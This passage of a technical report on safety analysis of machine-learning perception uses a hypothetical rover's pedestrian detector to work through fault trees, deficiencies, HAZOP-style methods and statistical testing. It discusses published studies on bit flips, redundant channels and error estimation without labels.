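Laskar and colleagues conclude that hardware faults could affect safety much more than the networks' ordinary inaccuracy. Their figures don't support this as it stands, because 26% of the errors caused by bit flips were dangerous, not 26% of all images. The ImageNet classifiers get 20% to 30% of images wrong without any hardware fault. If about 6% of those mistakes are dangerous (26% divided by 4.1), the classifiers make dangerous mistakes on 1.3% to 1.9% of all images. A bit flip changed the prediction in 1% to 4% of runs, and 26% of that is 0.3% to 1%. So even if a bit flipped during every image, the flips would cause fewer dangerous mistakes than the network makes by itself, and real flips are rare. The comparison could turn out differently for a much more accurate network, and Laskar and colleagues expect the gap to widen as accuracy improves.

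How long the damage lasts also matters for the rover. A flip in a temporary value spoils one image out of 30, so it is left out of the tree, like the jolt from a kerb. A flip in a stored weight stays until someone reloads the program and can spoil the whole run. Laskar and colleagues did not test flips in the weights, so their experiment does not cover this more worrying case.

A flipped bit may produce a recognisable pattern of wrong answers. In *Bayesian Model for Trustworthiness Analysis of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Morozov, Valiev and colleagues (2020) flipped bits in VGG16 and VGG19, two older classifiers with 1,000 classes. They ran 100 experiments per layer on a sample of 5,000 images. Flips in the early layers concentrated the wrong answers in a few "sink" classes, which differed from layer to layer, while flips in the deeper layers spread the errors almost evenly across classes.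 They suggest running the classifier again when it returns a sink class, and suspecting permanently damaged memory when it returns several such answers in a row.

The rover would benefit little from this, because its detector outputs a single score rather than classes in which errors could concentrate. Morozov and colleagues also assume in their calculations that the classifier is always right when no bit flips. This simplifies the model, but an engineer with a suspicious answer needs to know whether a bit flip or an ordinary classifier mistake caused it.

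### Following the development

In the mapping branch, the network only calculates what its weights dictate, so the analyst has to ask how the weights came to be what they are. For the crouching man there are at least five places to look:

- Specification: nobody wrote down that the detector must recognise people in any posture.
- Data coverage: somebody did, but the training images contain hardly any crouching people.
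- Labels: the images exist, but the labellers overlooked the crouching people in them.
- Training objective: there are 40 correctly labelled crouching people among 100,000 images, and the average loss barely changes if the network gets all 40 wrong.
- Chance: training starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, and another run on the same data might have given the man 0.58.

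Unlike the signal branches, this list is not guaranteed by logic to be complete. Reviewers can say whether a picture shows a person, but they have no comparable test for a training set, which is neither true nor false. A collection of 100,000 street images could lack any number of things, such as people in wheelchairs, people carrying ladders or people in carnival costumes. The analyst can always make the tree formally complete by adding a box labelled "other", but that box doesn't identify a specific cause.

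The headings also overlap. A specification that mentioned posture might have prevented the gap in the data, and an objective that counted each of the 40 a hundred times might have made up for it.

### Weakness and trigger

The development causes explain why the detector is weak, but not why it missed someone that evening after weeks without a miss. In ISO 21448 terms, the weakness is a functional insufficiency, and whatever exposed it that evening is a triggering condition. The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from behaviour that deviates from the specification. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE*, ISO 26262 covers the insufficiencies of AI components poorly, whereas ISO 21448 explicitly includes them.

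A formula from Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, helps to tell insufficiencies of specification from those of performance. Burton treats a safety requirement as a contract:

for all inputs i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever an input i meets the assumptions A, the output M(i) of the machine-learning system must meet the guarantees G. If the rover's contract assumes that people walk upright, the detector still satisfies the contract when it misses the crouching man, and the insufficiency is in the specification. If the assumptions allow any posture, the same miss violates the contract, and the insufficiency is one of performance.

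Burton arranges the causes in a chain, adapting computer science's sequence of fault, error and failure to a component in which nothing breaks. Limits of the training data or of the model's design cause an insufficiency, certain inputs expose it, and the model produces an error. The error becomes a failure of the machine-learning system only if the processing after the model does not compensate for it well enough. Burton leaves computing errors to the existing standards for hardware and software faults, so the chain covers the rover's mapping branch and part of delivery but not execution.

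In an example analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton traces missed pedestrians to two insufficiencies. The network may generalise poorly, for instance because of an incomplete specification, or it may react too strongly to minor changes in the image. Burton proposes countering poor generalisation with a balanced training set during development and a comparison with other sensors in operation. The rover's ultrasonic channel would allow such a comparison. Burton also traces false alarms and wrong classes to poor generalisation, so an analyst cannot predict the kind of error from this insufficiency alone.

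In a fault tree, an AND gate joins the weakness and its trigger. Zeller calls the combination a deficiency. Take a detector whose training images included little rain:

- Deficiency: the detector misses people in heavy rain
  - AND gate
    - Functional insufficiency: after training with few rainy images, the network recognises people poorly in rain
    - Triggering condition: it is raining heavily now

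The small number of rainy images is the suspected cause of the insufficiency, not the insufficiency itself. A network trained on few rainy images may still perform well in rain, and an engineer can check this by testing it on rainy images.

This AND gate offers much less protection than the one between two batteries, although both have the same symbol. Each battery is normally charged, so the lamp goes out only after two separate events. The detector's weakness has been there since release, so a single event, the next downpour, is enough to make it fail.

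An engineer who buys a detector may know nothing about its training. ISO 21448 allows the supplier to develop such a part separately, on documented assumptions about its use and about how often each insufficiency may appear. As *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains for a part that plans a car's path, the supplier then documents the triggering conditions it found and the resulting insufficiencies. The buyer can copy these into the tree but still depends on the supplier for anything missing from the list.

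### Component fault and deficiency trees

A tree that contains all of this for a whole vehicle soon becomes too large for one drawing. In 2003, Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mäckel proposed component fault trees, which give each component a small tree of its own. *ArChes* (2021), a paper on generating such trees automatically, explains the parts. An output failure mode is a failure visible at the component's output, and an input failure mode is a failure that arrives from outside. The gates and basic events between them describe what the component itself contributes. Connecting the components connects their trees, and removing the input and output failure modes leaves an ordinary fault tree. The method therefore can express only what an ordinary tree can, but engineers can reuse the component trees, and different experts can draw them.

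Zeller extends this to learned components with the component fault and deficiency tree (CFDT). The slides define it as a list of eight parts:

CFDT = (IFM, OFM, B, D, M, G, SubCFDT, C′)

The letters have no key, but most of their meanings follow from the description above. IFM and OFM are the input and output failure modes, B the basic events, G the gates, SubCFDT the trees of smaller components inside this one, and D the set of deficiencies. M presumably stands for mitigation measures, and C′ for the connections between the elements. Zeller's definition of an ordinary component fault tree has neither D nor M.

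For the rover's detector, the output failure mode is "no report although a person is in the path". One input failure mode, which comes from the camera, is "the picture does not show the person". "Flipped bit in a stored weight" is a basic event, and "misses people in heavy rain" is a deficiency. A mitigation measure might be a rain sensor that slows the rover to a crawl. It adds an AND gate, because the deficiency now leads to harm only if the rain sensor also fails.

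Zeller tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle that resembles this report's rover. *PANORover*, by Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, describes an early version with three infrared distance sensors at each end and a front camera. A neural network uses the camera images to recognise traffic signs and more distant objects, which the infrared sensors can hardly detect. A person steers by remote control, and the vehicle overrides the commands when it has to brake. The version in Zeller's later presentation has ultrasonic distance sensors and uses a YOLO detector to find pedestrians.

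The analysis started from two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. The engineers used an existing design model of the vehicle to draw one CFDT for each physical component, working from the motors back to the sensors. The tree for the perception component contains the network's deficiencies, and the tree for sensor fusion shows how these deficiencies combine with failures of the distance sensors. The engineers then looked for the minimal cut sets, which could now include both broken parts and deficiencies, such as a failed ultrasonic sensor and a detector that is weak in rain.

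Zeller reports that the cut sets show where a mitigation measure is missing and give reviewers a starting point. For example, a cut set with a single deficiency means that one weakness and its trigger are enough for a collision. The method can show that the risks in the tree have been mitigated, but not that all risks have been, as Zeller claims. Elsewhere in the presentation, Zeller claims only that the method helps to keep the number of unknown failures small. The case study is a feasibility demonstration by the method's developer, with no comparison group of engineers who analysed the same vehicle with ordinary fault trees.

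Zeller acknowledges other limits. A vehicle in the open world meets different hazards in different situations, each with its own deficiencies, and a model with several top events is more complex. There is no established way yet to assign a probability to a deficiency. Zeller also doubts that a weakness and its trigger should always be combined into one symbol.

The rover shows why this last doubt is justified. Suppose that heavy rain exposes a weakness in the camera channel (I₁) and another in the ultrasonic channel (I₂). If each channel has its own deficiency, D₁ and D₂, the cut set is {D₁, D₂}, which looks like two separate pieces of bad luck. Written out, with R for rain, it becomes

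D₁ · D₂ = (I₁ · R) · (I₂ · R) = I₁ · I₂ · R

because "rain and rain" is just rain. Both weaknesses are permanent, so one shower is enough to blind both channels. The folded version hides this and invites the same mistake as treating two batteries of the same age as independent. Any triggering condition that affects more than one component should therefore have its own symbol.

### A physician behind the AND gate

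In a hospital, the mitigation measure can be a person. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, analyse a scan in which a model marks possible tumours and physicians then decide on the treatment. Simplified, their tree looks like this:

- Top event: the patient receives the wrong treatment
  - OR gate
    - The staff administer the treatment wrongly
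    - The prescription is wrong
      - AND gate
        - The model's output is faulty, because of its input or because of the model itself
        - The physicians do not recognise the error

Before drawing the tree, Mercolli and colleagues did an FMEA. They scored each cause from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how likely it is to go undetected, and multiplied the three scores:

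| Cause of a faulty model output | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A non-robust model is one whose output changes a lot when its input changes slightly. Mercolli and colleagues built one, a network that outlines the liver in CT scans. Its outlines matched the correct ones well, with an overlap score of 0.857 out of 1. A carefully calculated change to a scan, hardly visible to a person, made the outline clearly worse.

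They stress that the scores are only illustrations and question whether multiplying them is meaningful. They focus on the AND gate. If the physicians reliably catch the model's errors, a second round of the FMEA can give a lower score for lack of detectability. Lowering that score from 10 to 2, for example, would reduce the product from 240 to 48. Mercolli and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable model can be part of a safe procedure, though they advise against relying on a single barrier.

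Whether the 2 is justified for the physicians depends on how they work. They are a real second channel if they read the whole scan before seeing the model's marks. If they only check the marked spots, they will overlook every tumour the model overlooked, so the AND gate is wrong because the model's miss is enough to cause the failure. Penquitt and colleagues found that suggested labels swayed annotators in one dataset but not in another, which is a reason to test this in each hospital.

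### Searching for omissions with guide words

All these trees still depend on somebody thinking of the causes. The chemical industry uses the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to prompt people to do this. A team of experts goes through a plant part by part and combines each property, such as flow or temperature, with fixed guide words: no, more, less, part of, other than. The results, such as "no flow" and "more temperature", are called deviations, and the team asks what could cause each one and what would follow.

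*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues) adapts this to machine learning in a method called HILLS, which works on three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. The paper's example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a YOLO detector to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" in the data flow from camera to detector leads to an erratic course. One possible cause is a gap in the sensor data, and one remedy is to add an acoustic guidance system as a second channel.

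At the development level, the guide words need new meanings. "Less", which in a chemical plant means too little of an additive, here means too little data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting. The team found that the causes of low accuracy included labelling mistakes and missing or incomplete data. It also listed deliberate attacks, such as contaminated training data, which don't fit neatly under any of the five headings for the crouching man. An earlier method, CV-HAZOP, applies guide words to computer vision, including features of the scene such as the lighting and the objects in view.

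For the rover, "less" together with "images of crouching people" describes the gap in the data exactly, and "part of" together with "labelling instructions" might show that the instructions never mention posture. But somebody must first think of posture as a property to combine with a guide word, because guide words mainly help analysts notice deviations in properties they have already identified.

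In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues start from the work process instead. They divide machine-learning development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. The table they provide for engineers to fill in already lists failures and countermeasures for each step. A data request, for example, may be incomplete, have the wrong priorities or come so late that the seasons have changed. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help engineers identify the possible failures of each step.

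Some of the table's entries are weak. For inadequate data preparation, Schmitt and colleagues recommend documenting the transformations, which helps to find a mistake later but does not prevent it. For the training step, they discuss overfitting, underfitting, the wrong choice of algorithm and poor settings, but not variation between training runs. They also don't treat labelling as a separate step, whereas Qi and colleagues do. The two teams thus divide the same kind of project differently, as one would expect if no complete list exists. It is reasonable to expect the method of Schmitt and colleagues to be useful, but they have not yet demonstrated it on a real example, as they plan to.

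### Language models and finished trees

Language models might be able to suggest missing causes, since their training data includes a great deal about how machines and software fail. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) tests a related skill, using a complete fault tree to diagnose a breakdown. The model receives the tree as text and talks to a simulated user whose machine has broken down. It asks about one possible fault at a time and proposes repairs. The user answers vaguely and at some point takes back an earlier statement, so the model has to return to a previous branch. It passes only if it finds exactly the right set of faults within a limited number of turns.

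The test has 3,130 cases from 126 trees, with about 140 nodes per tree. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving 53.76% of the cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did best among the openly available models, solving 41.40%. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor planning. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Every fault that the user's machine can have is already in the tree, so a model can score 100% without suggesting a cause that the tree lacks. Wang and colleagues did use language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to draw most of the trees. Human experts drew the other three as examples, and experts reviewed the results. But the benchmark does not score this step, so it doesn't show whether a language model, when asked why a detector misses pedestrians, would suggest a case like a man tying his shoe.

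## Putting rates on the tree and testing them

The rover's first fault tree assigned a miss probability of 0.02 per encounter to the camera channel and 0.05 to the ultrasonic channel. Such a number makes sense for a relief valve, because valves corrode and stick, and one that opened yesterday may stay shut today. The detector, however, gives the image of the crouching man the same score every time.

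### A probability for a part that never varies

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper about aircraft, puts the chance in the inputs and not in the component. Let Pr(x) be how often the input x turns up in use, and let e(x) be 1 if the component gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Adding up over all inputs gives the failure probability:

P(wrong) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x)

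The value of e(x) does not change after training, but Pr(x) depends on the street. The rover's 0.02 therefore means that the camera channel gets 2% of encounters wrong, with each kind of encounter weighted by how often it occurs. The channel misses the crouching man every time he kneels in that spot in that light, so its chance of noticing him there is zero, not 98%.

A spare copy of the detector therefore doesn't reduce missed detections. A second computer running the same detector on the same images misses exactly the same people, so the probability that both miss is still 0.02, not 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. A second relief valve does help, because it probably won't stick on the same day as the first.

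The number also belongs to a place, as the street with the playground showed. The weather has the same effect as posture. If rain falls during 10% of encounters, and the camera channel misses 11% of pedestrians in rain and 1% in dry weather, its overall miss rate is

0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.011 + 0.009 = 0.02

In a city where it rains during 30% of encounters, it is 0.04.

The first term of the sum may also be a way to quantify a deficiency, for which Zeller found no established method. The value for "misses people in rain" is the probability of the trigger, rain, times the miss rate while it lasts, or 0.011. This slightly overstates the effect of the rain, since the channel would have missed about 1% of those people in dry weather too.

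Pai has to justify putting a failure probability for a learned component into a fault tree, because civil aviation sets such probabilities only for hardware. For software, it prescribes how rigorously developers must work, on the view that they should find and correct mistakes. A learned component will probably still get some inputs wrong even after rigorous development, so Pai gives "insufficient performance" its own basic event alongside the random hardware failures.

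### From the tree to a test

Engineers can use a fault tree to calculate the rate of the top event from the rates of its parts, or they can set a limit for the top event and derive limits for the parts. For example, suppose the rover may fail to brake in at most one encounter in a thousand, and the ultrasonic channel misses in 0.05 of encounters. If the two channels miss independently, the camera channel may miss in at most 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02 of encounters.

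Aoki, Kawakami and colleagues use the downward direction in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems by Fault Tree and Testing* (2018). They extended fault tree analysis to handle datasets. The analysis yields the recognition rate that the system is expected to reach, and a statistical evaluation of test results then shows whether a trained classifier reaches it. They tried this on a neural network that recognises handwritten characters, and they believe it can be extended to other uses of machine learning. Characters are easier to test on than a rover's video because each one is a separate picture with a known answer.

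For the rover, a tree tied to datasets might look like this:

- The camera channel misses a pedestrian: at most 0.02
  - OR gate
    - It misses one in rain (10% of encounters): at most 0.11, tested on encounters recorded in rain
    - It misses one in dry weather (90% of encounters): at most 0.01, tested on encounters recorded in dry weather

Giving each branch its own collection keeps a large number of easy dry encounters from hiding poor results in the rain. It also makes clear that the 10% and 90% are assumptions, which somebody can check against weather records.

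### How many clean results are enough

Suppose that a channel misses a share p of encounters, and the engineers pick n encounters at random from the conditions of use. The probability that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want a channel that is too poor to pass such a test at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.02 the right-hand side is 148.3, so they need 149 independent images without an error. The rover's top event covers a whole encounter, so testing it requires 149 encounters without a miss. The 30 images from one encounter count as one trial because they show the same person in the same light.

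| Miss rate to rule out | Independent encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.02 | 149 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0002 | 14,978 |

The required number is always close to 3/p. A clean result means that a channel with a miss rate of 2% or more would have produced this result at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the miss rate is below 2% with a probability of 95%, because that probability would depend on what the engineers believed beforehand.

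Good channels often fail this test. A channel that misses 1% of encounters, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 without a miss. The engineers can allow one miss if they test 236 encounters, but they have to decide this in advance. If they repeat the test with 149 fresh encounters each time a channel fails, a channel with a miss rate of exactly 2% has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The test also assumes that somebody knows the right answer for every encounter. Estimating error rates without labels is a separate problem.

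Counting failures treats a narrow success and a clear one alike. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, use the scores themselves. They consider a classifier that chooses class 1 if the score is above zero, and assume that the scores of true class 1 cases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of missing such a case is then Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Tests provide only estimates of μ and σ, so Günther and Liggesmeyer calculate this probability from pessimistic values and add the probability that those values are not pessimistic enough. They choose the degree of pessimism that makes the total smallest, and an engineer can enter that total in a fault tree as a single number.

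In a simulation with 200 test cases from one class, the classifier got six wrong, or 3%. The bell curve alone gave an error rate of 2.7%, and the cautious version gave 7.3%. Assuming a bell curve helped little here, since counting the errors gives an upper limit of about 5.8% with 95% confidence. That limit is not quite comparable with the 7.3%, which also includes the risk that the estimates are wrong.

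The assumption often fails as well. When Günther and Liggesmeyer applied the method to breast cancer data, the scores of malignant samples passed a test for normality, but those of benign samples did not. The scores from the rover's detector would probably fail too, because upright people would form a cluster of high scores and crouching people a smaller cluster below the threshold. A single bell curve fitted to both would not describe either cluster.

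With either method, testing the two channels separately takes far fewer encounters than testing the rover as a whole. Ruling out miss rates of 0.02 and 0.05 takes 149 + 59 = 208 clean encounters, and multiplying the two limits gives 0.001. Ruling out 0.001 directly takes 2,995 clean encounters. Multiplying the limits is valid only if the channels miss independently.

### Rain on both channels

Rain also scatters ultrasonic pulses. Suppose that the ultrasonic channel misses 32% of pedestrians in rain and 2% in dry weather, which averages out at the familiar 0.05. Suppose also that, within each kind of weather, the two channels miss independently:

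| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Ultrasonic misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.0352 |
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0037 |

The last figure is the weighted sum of the two above it: 0.1 × 0.0352 + 0.9 × 0.0002 = 0.0037. The rover's rate of failing to brake is almost four times the product of the averages. About 95% of these failures happen in the rain, although only 10% of the encounters do.

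Safety engineers call the rain a common cause. Measuring each channel's average miss rate separately doesn't reveal it, even when both averages are correct. Miss rates of 0.02 and 0.05 are compatible with any joint rate from 0, if the channels never miss the same person, to 0.02, if the ultrasonic channel fails whenever the camera does. To detect a common cause, engineers have to run both channels on the same encounters, or at least test each channel in each kind of weather.

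Given the breakdown by weather, one repair is to keep the rover in its garage when it rains. With the same detector and sensors, it then fails to brake in 0.0002 of encounters, well inside the limit of 0.001. Moving it to the city where it rains during 30% of encounters doubles the camera's miss rate but nearly triples the joint rate, to 0.0107.

### From a tree to a network of probabilities

A fault tree can represent the rain as an OR gate over "rain, and both channels miss" and "dry, and both channels miss". With four such conditions, each present or absent, it would need sixteen branches. A Bayesian network is a more compact way of writing this down. It is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and, for every item, a table of probabilities given its causes. In the rover's network, one arrow runs from rain to the camera's miss (C) and another from rain to the ultrasonic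 channel's miss (U). With R for the weather, the diagram stands for the formula

P(R, C, U) = P(R) · P(C given R) · P(U given R)

The top event's table in the Bayesian network contains only zeros and ones, which encode the AND gate. The other tables hold five numbers: 0.1 for the rain and two miss rates for each channel. Analysts can redraw any fault tree as a Bayesian network in this way, and can also give an item more than two states, such as dry, drizzle and downpour.

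The same calculation can be used to work back from a failure to its likely causes. If the camera channel has missed somebody, the probability that it was raining rises from 10% to 0.011 / 0.02 = 55%. If both channels missed, it is 95%. An investigator who has no other information about the encounter can use these probabilities to rank the possible causes, but only those that appear in the diagram.

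The tables are hard to fill in. Rain's share of encounters can come from weather records or the rover's logs, and the miss rates can come from labelled tests in each kind of weather. With rain, dusk, a crouching person and a muddy lens as four yes-or-no causes, each channel's table has sixteen rows. Ruling out a 2% miss rate in every row would take 16 × 149 = 2,384 encounters without a miss per channel. Several rows will have no data, because a rover may go a year without meeting somebody crouching at dusk in the rain while its lens is muddy.

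In practice, somebody has to estimate the empty rows. One shortcut, the noisy-OR, gives each cause i its own probability qᵢ of making the channel miss, adds a background rate q₀, and assumes that the causes act separately:

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − q₀) · (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · …

where the product includes only the causes that are present. Four causes then need five numbers instead of sixteen. With a background rate of 0.01, the camera's 0.11 in rain corresponds to about 0.10 for the rain itself. If dusk has 0.05, the formula gives a miss rate of about 0.15 for a rainy dusk. But a wet pavement reflects headlights at dusk and not at noon, so the true figure could be far higher. If nobody tests the detector on rainy evenings, the network will report 0.15 with the same confidence as the numbers that came from tests.

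### Twelve images of a runway sign

Independence is also an issue within a single channel. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches an area marked with a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network checks each image for the sign. If the network detects it in enough images out of a group of twelve, further software confirms the sign and the crew get an alert.

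In an earlier safety study from 2024, Dmitriev and colleagues drew a fault tree for this system, but Pai considers part of it mistaken. They distinguished loss of the alert, where the function is unavailable and the crew don't know it, from malfunction of the alert. They listed only false alarms as malfunctions and treated a missing alert as a loss. However, an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is running, because the network did not recognise the sign. Pai therefore moves the missing alert to the malfunction branch.

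Pai keeps the study's numbers. Aviation rules allow a failure with minor consequences, such as this one, a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The fault tree assigns 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight involves two signs, so this is halved to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each taxi operation.

The next step is to turn this into a requirement for single images. Suppose the software confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images contain a detection. It then fails if seven or more are misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the probability of failure is

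P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are the misses. This reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the calculated failure probability down to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The earlier study had settled on a miss rate of up to 0.19 and five detections, using an approximation that Pai finds poorly justified. In the formula above, with eight misses now needed for a failure, those values give about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

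So a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may fail once in 5,000 taxi operations. As with the rover's 30 images, this holds only if the misses are independent. A network that recognises nine signs out of ten in every image, but never recognises the tenth because its paint has faded, has the required miss rate of 0.1 per image. Yet it fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

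Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but says the calculation only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic sequences of images. Pai also argues that random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, which would make the derived figures a tolerable worst case. The network with the faded sign is a counterexample, since it satisfies the requirement for single images but violates the objective from which that requirement was derived. It does fail a separate requirement, Pai's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation. Testing that limit directly requires 14,978 independent approaches without a failure, and showing that the network meets the figure of 0.1 per image is not a substitute for that test.

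Another of Pai's requirements limits misses to 18.7% of the images in a set of twelve, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. If this limit applies to every set, it allows at most two misses per set, although the software tolerates six. A network that misses exactly 10% of images at random would exceed the limit in about 11% of sets.

For testing the network on single images, Pai calculates a minimum of 26,393 independent samples. By the zero-error formula, ruling out a miss rate of 0.1 takes only 29. Pai's number answers a more demanding question. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average measured in a sample can stray from the true average:

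n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε = 0.012 is the permitted discrepancy, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001 is the permitted probability of exceeding it. The test measures the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, whatever that rate is, and errors during the test do not invalidate it. Pai calls the result pessimistic because the inequality makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. If the true rate is near 0.1, the usual normal approximation needs about 6,800 samples for the same precision. Both calculations assume that the images are independent.

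The derivation covers only missed signs, not false alarms, and assumes a working camera, intact data links and no objects that resemble the sign. Pai acknowledges that ignoring wrong detections in single images makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Six channels on a freight train

A driverless freight train needs far lower failure rates. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, analyse an unstaffed train that runs on ordinary, unfenced tracks at up to 120 km/h. Their top event is the obstacle detection system reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in over a thousand years of continuous running. They justify this rate on the grounds that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

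A detection module contains two channels, each with its own camera. One channel analyses its images with a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing without machine learning. A voter compares the results and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The fault tree therefore has two main branches. In one, the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement. In the other, both channels fail at once. In the calculations, sensor and voter faults add very little to the module's failure probability, so it is essentially the product of the two channels' miss rates.

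From published results, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that neither kind of image analysis currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles. They assume 4% for each, which gives 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 for a module. They also assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice every 24 hours. A single module then fails about

(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour

Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this, which does not follow from their formula, but either figure is hundreds of times too high. They therefore combine three modules, with different training and different software, and let the train brake unless all three agree that the track is clear:

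(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That is almost 300 times better than necessary, even though each of the six channels misses one obstacle in 25. The calculation is the same as for the rover, but it multiplies six factors instead of two, so an error in the independence assumption can make the result correspondingly more wrong.

Gleirscher and colleagues give reasons for treating the channels as independent: they have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and cables. Weather remains a common cause, since fog or snow affects every camera. They expect at least one channel to detect it, because dense fog produces identical images without shapes and a snowstorm produces something like white noise. The train then makes an emergency stop. Their expectation seems reasonable for weather that wipes out the picture, but not for rain like the rover's, which leaves a clearly recognisable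 image and still raises the miss rate elevenfold.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for the remaining risk, that the two image-analysis programs, called channels, judge pictures in a similar way. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two patterns of marks are associated. If they are, the engineers retrain the neural network on other data or change its structure. If the test finds no association, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently.

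That conclusion is too strong. One channel might recognise a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its roof, so their essential pixels would differ, yet both might miss a grey car at dusk. Failing to find an association in a limited sample also doesn't prove that there is none. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct, but at the assumed rate this happens only 16 times in 10,000.

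The design can tolerate very little dependence between its channels. At two occasions every 24 hours, a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per occasion. A kind of obstacle that defeats all six channels may therefore account for no more than about one occasion in 830,000. If one occasion in 10,000 involves a grey tarpaulin that none of the channels recognises, the train exceeds the tolerable rate by a factor of about 80, however well the channels do on everything else. Gleirscher and colleagues themselves note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults and does not consider failures caused by imperfect machine learning.

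*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a longer report from the same research group, also allows for unknown kinds of obstacle. It divides the possible images into classes whose members the neural network treats alike. Testers draw random pictures of obstacles until they have covered every known class, and repeat this many times. From the results they estimate the error rate p and the probability p_u that a picture belongs to a class nobody has discovered. To be safe, they assume that the network misses every obstacle in such a class, so its total error rate is p + p_u.

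This is sound for one channel, provided that the pictures represent what ends up on railway tracks. If the collection has no tarpaulins, testers can't learn from it how the channel handles them, however many pictures they draw. The sum is less helpful for all six channels together, because the dangerous undiscovered class is one that they all miss. By the zero-error formula, showing with 95% confidence that such a class makes up less than 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of obstacles would take about 2.5 million independent pictures with no obstacle that all six channels miss.

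## Noticing misjudgements when there are no labels

People can label a test collection, though they make a few mistakes. The rover's 288,000 images a day arrive without labels, so the engineers depend on substitute oracles. Some identify particular outputs that are probably wrong, and others only estimate the share of outputs in a batch that are wrong.

### A second detector

In 1981, Davis and Weyuker suggested that testers without an oracle should have a second program written independently to the same specification, run both programs on the same inputs, and investigate every difference. They called the second program a pseudo-oracle. The rover's engineers could do the same with a second detector trained by another team.

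Suppose the two detectors disagree on 60 of 1,000 unlabelled images. On each of those 60, one reports a pedestrian and the other doesn't, so exactly one of them is wrong. If b is the share of images on which both are wrong, their error rates add up to

e₁ + e₂ = 0.06 + 2b

The sum is therefore at least 6%, a bound that requires no labels. But b can be anything from 0 to 0.94. At the upper end, both detectors are wrong on all 940 images on which they agree, and each is wrong on, say, half of the other 60. That makes 970 errors each, or 97%. Such an error rate is implausible for a detector that has passed its tests, but the 1,000 images alone can't rule it out. A value of b = 0.05 is much harder to dismiss, and it raises the average error rate from 3% to 8%.

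Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, bases a logic for evaluation without an answer key on this asymmetry. Disagreement rules out some combinations of error rates, but complete agreement rules out none. Even a single detector's answers rule out some possibilities. For ten images, there are 286 combinations of how many contain a person, how many yes answers are right and how many no answers are right. If the detector answers yes four times and no six times, only 35 remain, because between 0 and 4 of the yes answers and between 0 and 6 of the no answers can be right. Those 35 still include the case where all ten answers are right and the case where all ten are wrong.

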